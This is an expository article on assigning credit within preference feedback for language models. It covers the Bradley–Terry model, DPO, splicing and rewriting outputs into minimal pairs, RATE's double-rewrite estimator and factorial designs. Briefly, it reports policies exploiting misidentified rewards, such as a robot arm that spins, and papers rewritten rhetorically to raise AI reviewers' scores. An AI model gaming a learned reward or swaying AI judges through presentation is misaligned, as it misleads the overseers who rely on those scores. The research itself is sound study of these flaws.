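# Localizing credit in preference feedback by recombining parts of outputs

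## What an overall preference leaves undetermined

Preference feedback is training data for AI systems in which a rater, either a person or another AI model, picks the better of two outputs. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots, use it to teach the models qualities that nobody knows how to write down as a rule, such as helpfulness or a fitting tone. Raters mostly express an overall preference, choosing between two whole outputs without giving a reason. Two answers to the same question usually differ in many ways, and the choice does not show which differences mattered.

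The credit problem is working out each component's credit, meaning its share of the preference for an output. A component is any part or property that someone could change while keeping the rest, such as a sentence, a claim, a reasoning step or the tone. One family of methods, which has no agreed name, approaches the problem by recombining components of different outputs and having raters compare the results.

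### How comparisons train a language model

A language model first learns to predict text by training on a very large amount of it. At that stage it may continue a question instead of answering it, so developers train it further. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book on this later training, gives the usual order as supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate good answers, then preference tuning, then reinforcement learning, in which the model tries out answers and is rewarded for good ones. *WildTrace* (2026) also describes combining all three as typical of current practice.

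The preference stage largely follows OpenAI's InstructGPT, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). Forty contractors wrote example answers for the system to imitate, then ranked several of its outputs for each prompt in a set of about 33,000. The researchers used the rankings to train a reward model, a second network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. They then used reinforcement learning to adjust the language model, called the policy in this role, until its answers scored higher. Raters preferred the outputs of a policy with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

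A reward model needs a rule that connects scores with choices. The common one is the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the two answers, $r(x,y)$ is the score of an answer, and the left-hand side is the probability that a rater prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$. The logistic function $\sigma$ turns the difference in scores into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 0.4 gives 60% and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible under this formula.

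Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to do without the separate reward model. Reinforcement learning on preferences normally maximises the reward minus a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. The policy that solves this problem exactly has a simple form: each answer keeps its original probability, multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. Read in reverse, the same equation gives the reward in terms of the policy, as $\beta$ times the logarithm of how much more probable the answer has become, plus a term that depends on the prompt alone. That last term cancels in any comparison of two answers to one prompt. Putting the remainder into the Bradley–Terry formula yields the loss of direct preference optimization (DPO):

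$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{comparisons}} \ln \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,G(y_w) - G(y_l)\,]\big), \qquad G(y) = \ln \pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \ln \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

The sum runs over the $N$ comparisons in the dataset, each between a winning answer $y_w$ and a losing answer $y_l$. $G(y)$ is the logarithm of the factor by which training has multiplied the probability of answer $y$. $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the policy, with adjustable parameters $\theta$, gives to answer $y$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ is the probability under the reference model, a frozen copy of the policy from before this stage. The positive number $\beta$ sets how strongly training holds the policy near that copy. The loss falls as training multiplies the winner's probability by a larger factor than the loser's.

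### One comparison and two raters

Suppose a student asks how to solve a math problem and a rater sees two answers. Answer A uses the correct method but has a curt tone and no worked example. Answer B uses a wrong method but has a warm tone and a worked example. Suppose also that an answer's value to the rater is the sum of the values of its components.

| Component | Answer A | Answer B | Worth to Rater 1 | Worth to Rater 2 |
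|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct method | yes | no | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Warm tone | no | yes | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Worked example | no | yes | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| *Total for A* | | | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| *Total for B* | | | 1.4 | 0.6 |

Raters 1 and 2 both put B ahead by 0.4, so under the Bradley–Terry formula each chooses B about 60% of the time. But Rater 1 values a correct method above everything else in the table, while Rater 2 hardly minds a wrong one. Asking them both the same question a thousand times would not reveal this difference, because any set of values in which warmth plus example minus method equals 0.4 fits the votes equally well, including one in which warmth is worth 0.4 and everything else is worth zero.

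Preference models also have a harmless ambiguity. Adding the same amount to the score of every answer to a prompt doesn't change the choices or, as Rafailov and colleagues prove, the best policy. The difference between Rater 1 and Rater 2 is more serious, because they agree about A and B but disagree about other answers that the policy might write. The same problem arises in robotics in another form. When a person compares two short stretches of robot movement, the usual model adds up a value for every step. *PAWS* (Taranovic, Celik and colleagues, 2026) points out that very different step values can produce the same sum and so the same label. Training then uses those step values individually, although the comparisons don't determine them.

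Real raters do differ in this way. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed 29,347 ratings that 1,396 people gave to answers. The opening survey had not asked about length, formatting or refusal language, but these were associated with the ratings at least as strongly as text measures of the qualities it did ask about. People also showed stable differences in how much weight they gave to several such features, most of all length. But the median was six conversations per person, so estimates of any one person's weights were poor.

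### What training does with the choice

Consider a simple reward model that gives each of the three components a weight, starting at zero. If it is trained only on the votes about A and B, each update raises the weights of the two components that B has and lowers the weight of the one that only A has, all by the same amount, until B leads by 0.4. Warmth and the worked example end up at about 0.13 each, and the correct method at about −0.13. Both raters in the table would most prefer an answer with all three components, but the fitted weights score B highest of all combinations, even though its method is wrong.

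A large network is more complicated than three weights, but its training signal has the same form. Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, describe how the standard method assigns one number to a whole answer and delivers it at the last token (a token is a word or piece of a word). In DPO, a single weight for each comparison multiplies the push towards the whole winning answer and away from the whole losing one. The tokens that state B's wrong method therefore carry the same weight as the encouraging ones. The push can also be large. If the policy fits a 60% preference for B exactly, the odds of B against A rise by a factor of $e^{0.4/\beta}$, or about 55 at $\beta = 0.1$.

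In *BA-DPO*, Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026) measured how much preference training can reinforce an incidental component of an answer. They added a signature to the end of each answer in a preference dataset and simulated raters who favoured some of the names. Between otherwise equal answers, a rater with the average simulated bias would pick the one with the favoured kind of name about 73% of the time. The starting policy, a small model with half a billion parameters, signed with a woman's name half the time, which rose to 96% after DPO. The names had influenced the votes, so DPO was right to give them credit, but it could not separate a liking for the name from the quality of the answer. The same study proves that votes alone are not enough to separate them. With 227 real annotators, DPO made the small model's answers about 96 tokens longer than the reference model's. Some of that added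 length may be an improvement, since longer answers are sometimes better.

### Why more comparisons help only sometimes

Training uses thousands of prompts, so a correct method will sometimes come with warmth and sometimes without, and these coincidences should average out. This works when the features' effects add, even if the pairs differ in several features at once. Suppose Rater 1 also compares a correct, curt answer with an example against a wrong, warm one without, and the correct answer leads by 0.8. In another pair, a correct, warm answer without an example leads a wrong, curt one with an example by 1.2. Together with the original 0.4, these leads give three equations for three unknowns, and the only solution is 1.0 for correctness, 0.8 for warmth and 0.6 for the example. In practice, this takes many votes, because a hundred votes fix a 60% share only to within about ten percentage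 points either way.

*Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) shows that when the reward is a weighted sum of known features, the error in the estimated weights shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of comparisons. But this bound covers only the directions in which the compared answers differed. Suppose that every warm answer in the dataset has a worked example and every curt one lacks it. Then even unlimited data would show only that warmth and a worked example are together worth 1.4 to Rater 1. Splits of 0.8 and 0.6 or 1.4 and 0 would fit the data equally well.

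Components seldom overlap as completely as that, but a strong correlation still causes problems. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, give the example of completeness and brevity, which rarely occur in the same answer. They also trained reward models on labels from a known formula that combined truthfulness with instruction-following, and varied how strongly the two qualities were correlated in the training pairs. As the correlation rose from 0 to 0.9, accuracy on pairs where the two qualities ran in opposite directions fell from 64.5% to 57.8%, where chance is 50%. Accuracy on new pairs similar to the training data fell only from 69.3% to 67.6%, so a developer who tested only on those would hardly have noticed the problem. Enough data could in principle have prevented the larger drop, because every combination of the two qualities still appeared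 occasionally in training.

A reward model can rank unseen pairs accurately and still produce a policy that fails at the task. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, trained reward models for simulated robots on 52,326 comparisons per task. For a robot arm that had to reach a target, the reward model ranked 96.6% of unseen pairs correctly. A policy trained on it reached the target in only 10% of attempts, compared with 83% for one trained on the true reward, and mostly spun the arm. In a feeding task, nearly all the example movements approached the patient's mouth from the front, so "further in this direction" predicted the labels as well as "closer to the mouth" did. The resulting policy carried the spoon towards and even behind the patient's head. A formula supplied the labels in both tasks, so careless raters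 were not the cause.

Developers can try to subtract a component they already suspect. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) did this with length in *Reward Bias Substitution*, penalising long answers while training a three-billion-parameter model against a reward model. The answers became shorter. They also expressed more confidence, and the model's accuracy on open-ended trivia questions dropped, neither of which happened without the penalty. The training pressure could plausibly have shifted from length to confidence, since raters may reward confidence even in a wrong answer, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns.

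The alternative is to collect different comparisons. In *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024) trace the credit problem to irrelevant differences between paired outputs and argue for pairs that differ as little as possible. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar call for data collection that deliberately varies chosen features. Researchers can change one component of an output, keep the rest, and ask raters to compare the two versions. For example, they can replace B's wrong method with A's correct one and keep B's tone and example. This produces a hybrid output, which combines components of both answers. The hybrid and the original B form a minimal pair, two outputs meant to differ in only one component. Rater 1 would choose the corrected version about 73% of the time and Rater 2 about 55%.

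## Building outputs that differ in one component

Changing one component of an answer can require changing others that depend on it. Suppose a student asks what a shirt cost before a 20% discount brought its price down to $40. Answer A reads, "Divide by 0.8: $50." Answer B reads, "Good question! Add the 20% back on. That gives $48. A coat on sale for $80 works the same way: add $16 and you get $96." If a researcher replaces only B's sentence about the method with A's correct method, the hybrid recommends dividing by 0.8 but still gives $48 as the result and still adds $16 to the price of the coat. A rater who rejects it may be reacting to the contradiction rather than the method. To remove the contradiction, the researcher also has to change both results and the coat calculation, and the hybrid then differs from B in everything that follows from the method.

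### What can count as a component

A text span, such as a phrase, a sentence or a paragraph, is the easiest component to mark because it has a beginning and an end. A researcher can cut it out without changing any other character, but other sentences may still depend on it. In answer B, "that" in "That gives $48" refers to the previous sentence, so replacing the previous sentence changes the meaning of the later one. The researcher can write out the reference in both versions before the swap ("Adding 20% gives $48"), which at least makes the dependence visible, or treat the two sentences as one span.

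A claim is a unit of meaning that may take up half a sentence or appear in several places, and other claims may support or presuppose it. In *RATE*, a study of how to measure what reward models respond to, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025) had a language model turn negative film reviews into positive ones. One reviewer had called a film the worst and, out of kindness, given it a 2 instead of a 1. The rewritten review calls the film the best but still gives it a 2.

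Reasoning steps depend on each other more strictly. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which presents a method for explaining reward models' scores, includes a model's incorrect solution of the equation 2v − 24 + 26 = 0. The first step gives 2v = 48 instead of 2v = −2, and the second divides by two to get v = 24. If a researcher corrects only the first step, the second still divides 48 by two, and a rater sees an inconsistent solution. If the researcher corrects both steps, the final answer becomes right, and a rater may prefer the new version for its answer, regardless of the reasoning. *InT* (2026) describes a training method in which a reasoning model compares its own reasoning with a solution written by a person, finds the step where it went wrong and proposes a replacement for that step alone. A person or model then has to rewrite the later steps, and the new continuation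 can differ from the old one in ways unrelated to the correction.

Tone, formality and complexity are properties of a whole text, although changing a single word is sometimes enough to shift one of them. He et al. make the sentence "You can expect around 70% accuracy" more assertive by changing "can" to "should". To make the same sentence sound more polished, they rewrite it as "You may anticipate an accuracy level of approximately 70%", which keeps hardly any of the original wording. When every word contributes to the tone, only the meaning can be held fixed, and it may change too. In an example from Reber et al., an answer listed what a degree in criminal justice is able to provide. Asked to make the sentiment negative and change nothing else, the rewriting model changed "able" to "unable", which altered a factual claim as well as the sentiment.

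### Splicing a part of one output into another

To splice, a researcher first divides outputs A and B into matching parts, such as the opening, the method, the result and the example. The researcher then replaces one part of B with the matching part of A, repairs any references the swap broke, and asks raters to compare the hybrid with the original B. Putting B's part into A gives a second test of the same component in a different context.

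Everything outside the slot can stay exactly the same, but the inserted part keeps all its own properties. "Divide by 0.8" is correct but curt, so a hybrid that contains it has a better method than B but is slightly less warm. Splicing suits self-contained components that the two outputs express in a similar style. It can't transfer a tone, because a warm sentence copied into a curt answer makes only that sentence warm.

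Researchers who work with images and video can isolate a region more strictly. *Risk-Controllable Multi-View Diffusion for Driving Scenario Generation* (2026) builds training pairs for a model that generates driving videos. The two members of each pair differ only in how much noise they contain inside a mask. *When Preference Labels Fall Short* (2026) uses one model to find the visually important regions of a photograph and another to regenerate them, and discards pairs in which the damage is too slight to see. A masked car may still cast a shadow on unmasked road, but changing the pixels inside a mask doesn't change the content of those outside it, whereas changing one sentence in a text can change what the others mean.

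A language model could also merge two answers, which would avoid visible seams. Developers already use such merging to improve answers, though not to assign credit. *A Dynamic Fusion Model for Consistent Crisis Response* (2025), for example, prompts a model to combine the strengths of two responses into one, given their scores for professionalism, actionability and relevance. But nobody controls which parts of the original answers the model keeps. In *An Inspectable LLM Council for Multi-Model Research Answer Aggregation* (2026), systems merged three models' answers to each of 100 tasks, and a model judge checked the results against a list of criteria. The merged answer nearly always met a criterion that all three answers had met. When only one of the three had met it, the merged answer did so 51% of the time with the more elaborate of two merging methods and 44% with the simpler one. So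 if a merged answer does badly, the component of interest may be missing from it.

No published study appears to have asked people to compare hybrids spliced from two complete model outputs. The closest case is *SENSESHIFT* (2026), a study of rewriting sentences to a chosen emotional tone. Eight volunteers saw a whole document, the sentence to replace and two candidate replacements from different models, and could choose either candidate, both or neither. The sample of stories supplied 55 such pairs. Both models wrote their sentences for that place in the document, so the study avoids the main difficulty of splicing. *Frankentext* (2025) does stitch texts together, from fragments of human writing. Annotators judged 30 stitched stories one at a time and compared 20 with ordinary generated ones, so their judgments apply to whole stories rather than to a single exchanged part. *When AI Gives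 Advice* (2025) had people rate advice from humans and from GPT-4o after a model, or a model and an expert, had edited it. The researchers deliberately left the lengths unmatched to keep the advice realistic, so a preference could come from the edit or from the length. None of these studies shows whether raters notice the joins in spliced answers, or how much the joins lower their ratings.

### Editing a marked span

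An editor can also write a new version of one passage to fit its surroundings, rather than import text. CLAIR, the revision method of D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, builds training pairs this way. He and colleagues use a more tightly specified procedure to test whether some behaviour explains why a reward model scored one answer above another. A language model first looks for the behaviour in each answer and quotes the words that show it. The researchers drop cases that are unclear or in which both answers show the behaviour. A second model, given the quoted words as an anchor, adds the behaviour to the lower-scoring answer and removes it from the higher-scoring one. It is instructed to preserve everything else, including errors, length and style, and to edit beyond the quoted words only where the answer would otherwise stop making sense. The reward model then scores both edited answers.

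In one example, the prompt states that FM systems are used for entertainment and asks what is used for entertainment. The behaviour being tested is whether the answer names the source of its information. Adding "According to the statement" to the weaker answer raised its score from −1.8 to −0.6, and removing the phrase from the stronger answer lowered its score from 2.3 to 0.9. The two results agree, although the first edit also changed "system" to "systems".

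Two other examples show how an edit that looks small can change more than its target. Asked "Why can cattle fly?", one model wrote a muddled answer that said cattle had wings but did not fly naturally. To add the behaviour of answering directly before giving context, the editor put "No—cattle cannot fly" at the front, and the score rose by 2.7 points. But the edit also supplied a clear, correct claim that the original lacked, and correctness may account for much of the rise. When the editor removed the behaviour from the better answer by moving the correct claim from the beginning to the end, the score fell by only 1.3. In the other example, the behaviour was inviting the user to say which type of wave they meant. Adding this to a poor answer raised the score by 2.5 points, but the invitation replaced an irrelevant closing question about waves on the moon, so the edit removed a flaw as well.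 Deleting a similar invitation from a good answer lowered the score by 0.3. Both additions clearly changed more than one thing, though the differences between gains and losses could have other causes, since the same component can be worth more in a weak answer than in a strong one.

He and colleagues had two language models grade the edits to 50 pairs of answers on a scale from 1 to 10. A high grade meant that the edit changed the target and little else. For removals, the anchored edits averaged 9.3 and 9.2 with the two judges, compared with 8.0 and 8.4 for a plain instruction to remove the behaviour. For additions, the gap was at most 0.2. The anchors may not explain all of the difference, because the procedure also screened out unclear behaviours and one of the judges had written the edits.

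Editing leaves most of the text unchanged only if the model follows instructions. *Teaching LLMs Human-Like Editing of Inappropriate Argumentation via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists several ways models fail to do this. One model replaced the word "Sorry" with an unrelated sentence about self-protection, and others scattered changes across a long passage. The best edits in the study were as small as shortening "United States of America" to "United States". A program can prevent changes elsewhere by pasting the new span into the original text, but this brings back the broken references that letting the model change the surrounding text was meant to prevent.

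### Rewriting the whole text

For a property that runs through an entire text, the remaining option is to rewrite all of it. The researcher chooses the property, asks a language model for a version in which it is stronger or weaker, and pairs that version with the original or with another rewrite. Li, Sclar and colleagues (2025), in *PrefPalette*, did this for 19 properties of Reddit comments, among them formality, humour and empathy, with a model of 405 billion parameters as the rewriter. They state what a perfect rewrite of text $y$ would achieve when it sets property $a$ to level $l$:

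$$s(y_{a,l}) \approx s(y), \qquad A_a(y_{a,l}) \approx l, \qquad A_k(y_{a,l}) \approx A_k(y)\ \text{ for every other property } k$$

Here $s$ stands for the meaning of the text and $A_k$ for the level of property $k$. Two versions at different levels form a pair that needs no rater to label it, because the rewriter wrote one to be, say, more formal. But the formula describes a goal that is hard to reach for some of the 19 properties, such as directness and verbosity, since it is difficult to make a blunt comment less direct without adding words.

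Rewriting also introduces changes characteristic of the rewriter. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) used numerical representations of meaning to compare people's revisions of their essays with a language model's revisions. People's revisions moved the essays slightly in various directions, while the model's moved them further and mostly in the same direction, even when it was told to make minimal edits. Averaging measurements over many texts reduces random errors, but not a shift that is the same every time.

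Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?*, guarded against such shifts by rewriting each text in two opposite directions. Two models altered one aspect of presentation at a time in 120 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference, and five AI reviewers scored the results. Making a paper's contributions more prominent raised its overall score by 0.19 points on average, but making them less prominent also raised it, by 0.05. If the two directions had equal and opposite effects, prominence would account for a change of 0.07 either way, and the other 0.12 would come from having a model rewrite the paper at all. For claims of novelty, the changes were +0.19 and −0.35, and the same calculation gives a rewriting effect of −0.08. So either rewriting does not add a fixed bonus to every text or the two directions do not have equal and opposite effects, and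 comparing a rewrite with its original can overstate or understate the effect of the altered component.

### What RATE corrects and what it assumes

A counterfactual is the text as it would have been with one property changed and all others the same. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) acknowledges that ideal counterfactuals are intractable, so Crome, its method for training reward models on counterfactual pairs, uses approximations written by a language model. Reber and colleagues accept that rewrites are imperfect and try to make the errors cancel.

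Let $w$ be 1 if an answer $y$ has the property under study and 0 if it lacks it. Let $R(y)$ be the reward model's score, with the prompt left out for brevity, and let $\mathrm{Re}(y, w')$ be a rewrite of $y$ that sets the property to $w'$. The obvious estimate of what the property is worth compares each answer with one rewrite:

$$\delta_{\text{single}} = \begin{cases} R(y) - R(\mathrm{Re}(y,0)) & \text{if } w = 1 \\ R(\mathrm{Re}(y,1)) - R(y) & \text{if } w = 0 \end{cases}$$

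RATE, which stands for Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimators, rewrites the rewrite back to the original setting and compares the two rewritten texts:

$$\delta_{\text{double}} = \begin{cases} R(\mathrm{Re}(\mathrm{Re}(y,0),1)) - R(\mathrm{Re}(y,0)) & \text{if } w = 1 \\ R(\mathrm{Re}(y,1)) - R(\mathrm{Re}(\mathrm{Re}(y,1),0)) & \text{if } w = 0 \end{cases}$$

The comparison excludes the original answer. Averaging $\delta_{\text{double}}$ over the answers that had the property estimates its effect in those answers, and averaging over the answers that lacked it estimates the effect of adding it. The two averages can differ, so RATE reports both, along with their average weighted by group size.

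To test this, Reber and colleagues needed a property whose true value they knew. They chose whether a film review starts with a vowel, which should make no difference to a reward model. Then they added typos only to reviews that did start with one. GPT-4o, the rewriting model, tends to correct typos whether or not anyone asks. These are the scores for two of the reviews, with typos in 30% of the words of the first:

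| Review | Original | Rewrite | Rewrite of the rewrite | Single estimate | Double estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starts with a vowel, has typos | −7.6 | −5.6 | −5.6 | −2.0 | 0.0 |
| Starts with a consonant, no typos | −5.2 | −5.2 | −5.1 | 0.0 | −0.1 |

In the first row, the single-rewrite estimate wrongly attributes a two-point difference to the opening vowel when the typos caused it. The double-rewrite estimate is zero because it compares two texts without typos. Over the whole set of reviews, the single-rewrite estimate and a naive estimate, which compared the average scores of the two groups, both fell further below zero as the researchers added more typos. The double-rewrite estimate stayed close to zero.

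The theorem behind the method rests on two assumptions. Reber and colleagues divide the features of a text into the target $w$, features $z$ that the rewriter never touches, such as the language, and features $\xi$ that it may alter by accident, such as typos. They first assume that the accidental changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite: whichever way the model flips $w$, the new $\xi$ comes from the same distribution. Their other assumption is that accidental features add to the reward separately, so that $R = f(w,z) + g(\xi)$ for each prompt. For an answer that has the property, the two estimates then work out as:

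$$\delta_{\text{single}} = f(1,z) - f(0,z) + g(\xi) - g(\xi'), \qquad \delta_{\text{double}} = f(1,z) - f(0,z) + g(\xi'') - g(\xi')$$

The original features are $\xi$, and the first and second rewrites replace them with $\xi'$ and $\xi''$. Because $\xi'$ and $\xi''$ come from the same distribution, $g(\xi'') - g(\xi')$ is zero on average, which leaves only the value of the property. By the theorem, the error of the average shrinks with the square root of the number of answers. In the single-rewrite estimate, $g(\xi)$ still includes the effect of the original's typos. This error has the opposite sign for answers that lack the property, so the errors cancel if the two groups are the same size and typos are equally common in both. A single rewrite can therefore look reliable on balanced data but fail when an accidental feature is correlated with the target. In the table, the two single-rewrite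 estimates average −1.0, half the effect of the typos.

In a second test, the researchers replaced the reward model with a classifier that judges whether a text is positive or negative, and estimated the effect of length, which should again be about zero. They resampled about 9,000 film reviews so that the share of long reviews rose in steps from 50% to 100% among positive reviews and fell correspondingly among negative ones. The naive estimate changed greatly with the mix, the single-rewrite estimate started near zero and drifted downwards, and the double-rewrite estimate held steady. A third test varied the correlation between helpfulness and complexity in 5,148 answers scored by a real reward model. The naive estimate of the effect of helpfulness grew with the correlation, while both rewriting estimates stayed nearly constant, so the second rewrite made less difference than it had with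 the film reviews.

The naive method gave much larger effects than RATE for length, complexity and helpfulness on three widely used reward models, and smaller effects for sentiment. One of the three had been built to correct several suspected biases of another, including a bias towards longer answers. RATE's estimates indicate that this improvement was smaller than it had appeared, and that the newer model may have started to penalise complexity. Reber and colleagues suggest that the well-known length bias of reward models may be mostly an artefact of naive measurement. That conclusion depends on the two assumptions holding for length, where they are least plausible, because lengthening an answer adds material and shortening it removes material, so the accidental changes can easily differ by direction.

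Reber and colleagues publish some samples where the second rewrite can't undo the first. One answer, labelled as helpful, summarised a conversation about treatments for anxiety and scored 0.164. The unhelpful rewrite was "There are pills and talking", which scored 0.047. When asked to make that helpful again, the rewriter had nothing to work from and politely asked for more details, which scored 0.040. The single-rewrite estimate of the effect of helpfulness here is 0.117, while the double-rewrite estimate is slightly negative. RATE is therefore best suited to properties that a rewriter can remove and restore without losing content, such as formality. Additivity can also fail, for instance if a typo lowers the score of a formal answer more than that of a casual one. The theorem shows only that the method works when both assumptions hold; the method may also work in some cases where they don't.

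The same method is useful with human judges. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) used RATE's procedure to create pairs of answers that differ in the amount of a suspect feature, such as jargon, and collected human preferences on 100 pairs for each feature. Because both answers in a pair have been through the rewriter, raters can't simply choose the one with the tidier prose. However, they are comparing two machine-polished texts, and a component could be worth more or less in an unpolished answer. Reber and colleagues spent only about $60 to rewrite 25,000 film reviews.

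### Checking a minimal pair

The simplest check is to measure how much of the text has changed. Levenshtein distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into another. Counted in words, the assertive version of the 70% sentence is at distance 1 from the original and the polished version at distance 8. A raw distance is hard to interpret without knowing how much change the target required. In *When Models Edit Too Much*, Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026) solved this for code by planting errors in 400 working programs, so that they knew the smallest possible repair in advance. Even strong models changed more than they had to. Telling them to preserve the rest of the code cut the average excess distance from 0.195 to 0.131, about a third, and the share of programs that passed their tests rose by 2.3 percentage points. Such an instruction is therefore worth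 including, but the outputs still need checking. Prose has no known smallest repair, so there the distance serves mainly to flag outliers for someone to read, and it will miss small edits that reverse the meaning, such as changing "able" to "unable".

Researchers also need to check that the target changed and nothing else did. It is easy to forget to check that the target changed. In one of Reber and colleagues' samples, a model was supposed to make an answer about the woman at the well less helpful, but the answer's score was identical to five decimal places after each rewrite, so the model had probably returned it unchanged. Such pairs pull every estimate towards zero. Judges who don't know which version is which can assess whether the target differs. For example, in Pathmanathan and Huang's *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (2025), two language models checked that altered versions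 of harmless answers were still harmless. To check that nothing else changed, researchers can score both versions on the properties that should have stayed the same, beginning with length. A program can directly compare any elements that must not change at all. In their study of AI reviewers, Li and colleagues compared citations, labels, code and supported equations with those in the original paper, sent any violation back to the rewriter and discarded versions that it failed to repair.

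Reversing a rewrite also tests whether the rewriter changed only the target. If it did, the second rewrite should restore the original scores. Reber et al. tried this with sentiment on a dataset of chatbot answers, and the scores after two rewrites had clearly shifted from the originals. He et al. instead require a behaviour to raise the score when added and lower it when removed. With one reward model, their best explainer proposed behaviours that met the first condition 65% of the time and both conditions 48% of the time, so about a quarter of the behaviours that met the first condition failed the second.

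A placebo edit shows the effect of editing itself. *Answer Presence Drives RAG Rewriting Gains* (2026) studied systems that rewrite retrieved documents before another model answers a question from them. To find out how much accuracy depended on the correct answer being in the text, the researchers blanked out the answer and measured the loss in accuracy, then subtracted the loss from blanking out a different span with the same placeholder. A researcher testing a spliced hybrid could use a similar control by replacing B's sentence about adding 20% with a curt paraphrase in the style of answer A and having raters compare the result with the original B. If they like the edited version less, the new style or the splice has lowered its appeal, and the researcher can account for that when judging the hybrid with A's method.

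The hybrid must also make sense as a text. Pathmanathan and Huang check this automatically with perplexity, which is low when a language model can easily predict each word from the ones before. Perplexity picks up broken grammar and abrupt joins, but it can miss a fluent contradiction, such as a review that calls a film the best ever and gives it a score of 2. Readers are better at noticing contradictions. The annotators for *Frankentext* judged whether each stitched story was coherent and picked its faults from a list. The same questions would work for hybrids if readers saw each one alone, before any comparison. They should also read the unaltered outputs, because some of those are already incoherent. Discarding every pair that fails leaves only the components that are easy to separate from the rest of the output. The method in a worked solution is seldom one of these, though it may matter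 most to the student.

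## Choosing which hybrids to compare and computing credit

A researcher who can build coherent hybrids still has to decide which ones to show to raters. In the first example, answer A had only the correct method, while answer B had only the warm tone and the worked example. A hybrid can take each component from either answer, which makes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible outputs, counting A and B themselves. A minimal pair is two outputs that differ in exactly one component. Each component has four minimal pairs, because the other two components can be combined in 2 × 2 = 4 ways, so there are 12 minimal pairs in total.

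Three of the twelve pairs include B. Rater 1 would vote on them as follows:

| Comparison | Difference in value | Votes for the first output |
|---|---|---|
| B with the correct method, against B | 1.0 | 73% |
| B, against B without its warmth | 0.8 | 69% |
| B, against B without its example | 0.6 | 65% |

Solving the Bradley–Terry formula for the difference in value turns each win rate $p$ back into credit:

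$$r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The three win rates convert to 1.0, 0.8 and 0.6. Rater 2's win rates for the same comparisons would be 55%, 57% and 57%, so these comparisons distinguish two raters who looked identical when they compared A with B. If the researcher pools votes from equal numbers of both kinds of rater, the corrected method wins 64% of the time, which converts to 0.58. The average of the two raters' separate values is 0.6, so pooling gives a slightly low estimate even in this mild case.

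Win rates also contain sampling error. With a hundred votes on each pair, each value has a standard error of a little over 0.2. The researcher could be fairly sure that Rater 1 likes correct methods and worked examples, but not that the rater values the method more than the example.

### What eight ratings can show

The three pairs in the table make up a one-at-a-time design, which changes one component of an output at a time and compares each altered version with the original. A full factorial design uses all eight outputs. The difference is easiest to see with scores instead of votes. Suppose a researcher collects eight ratings, and each rating equals the output's value plus an independent random error with variance $s^2$.

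In the one-at-a-time design, the eight ratings cover B and its three altered versions, so each output gets two ratings. The estimated effect of a component is the difference between two averages of two ratings, with variance $s^2/2 + s^2/2 = s^2$. In the full factorial, each of the eight outputs gets one rating. Four of them have the correct method, so its estimated effect is the difference between two averages of four ratings, with variance $s^2/4 + s^2/4 = s^2/2$. Warmth and the worked example don't bias this estimate, because each appears in two of the four outputs on each side.

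The factorial design is more precise because every rating contributes to the estimates of all three effects. In the one-at-a-time design, a rating of B without its warmth contributes only to the estimate for warmth. Stat-Ease, a company that sells software for designing experiments, calculates that a one-at-a-time experiment would need 16 runs to match the precision of an eight-run factorial with three factors. The advantage grows with the number of components. With $k$ components and $N$ ratings split equally among the versions being rated, the variance of each estimated effect is $2(k+1)s^2/N$ in the one-at-a-time design and $4s^2/N$ in a balanced factorial, so with ten components the factorial is 5.5 times as efficient.

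The two designs also estimate different effects. A one-at-a-time design estimates simple effects, each being the effect of one component when all the others stay as they are in B. A factorial design estimates main effects, which average over the states of the other components. *Design of experiments with multiple independent variables* (2009) lists this distinction among the considerations for choosing a design. Someone who wants to know how to repair B needs the simple effects, while main effects are more useful for training a reward model that will score many kinds of answer.

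A fractional factorial design uses only some of the combinations, chosen to keep the components balanced. For three components, four of the eight outputs are enough: A, which has only the correct method; the answer with only warmth; the answer with only the worked example; and the answer with all three. Two of these four have the correct method, two are warm and two have an example. If each output gets two ratings, the variance of every effect is again $s^2/2$, so the researcher gets the precision of the full factorial while writing half as many outputs.

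Using only half of the eight outputs mixes each main effect with the interaction between the other two components. Suppose a rater values warmth and a worked example together at 0.4 more than the sum of their separate values. The four outputs then have values of 1.0, 2.8, 0.8 and 0.6, and the estimated effect of the method is $(1.0 + 2.8)/2 - (0.8 + 0.6)/2 = 1.2$. The true effect is 1.0, because the 0.4 bonus doesn't depend on the method. The other four outputs would give an estimate of 0.8. The error can't be detected from either half alone, and only the full set gives the right answer.

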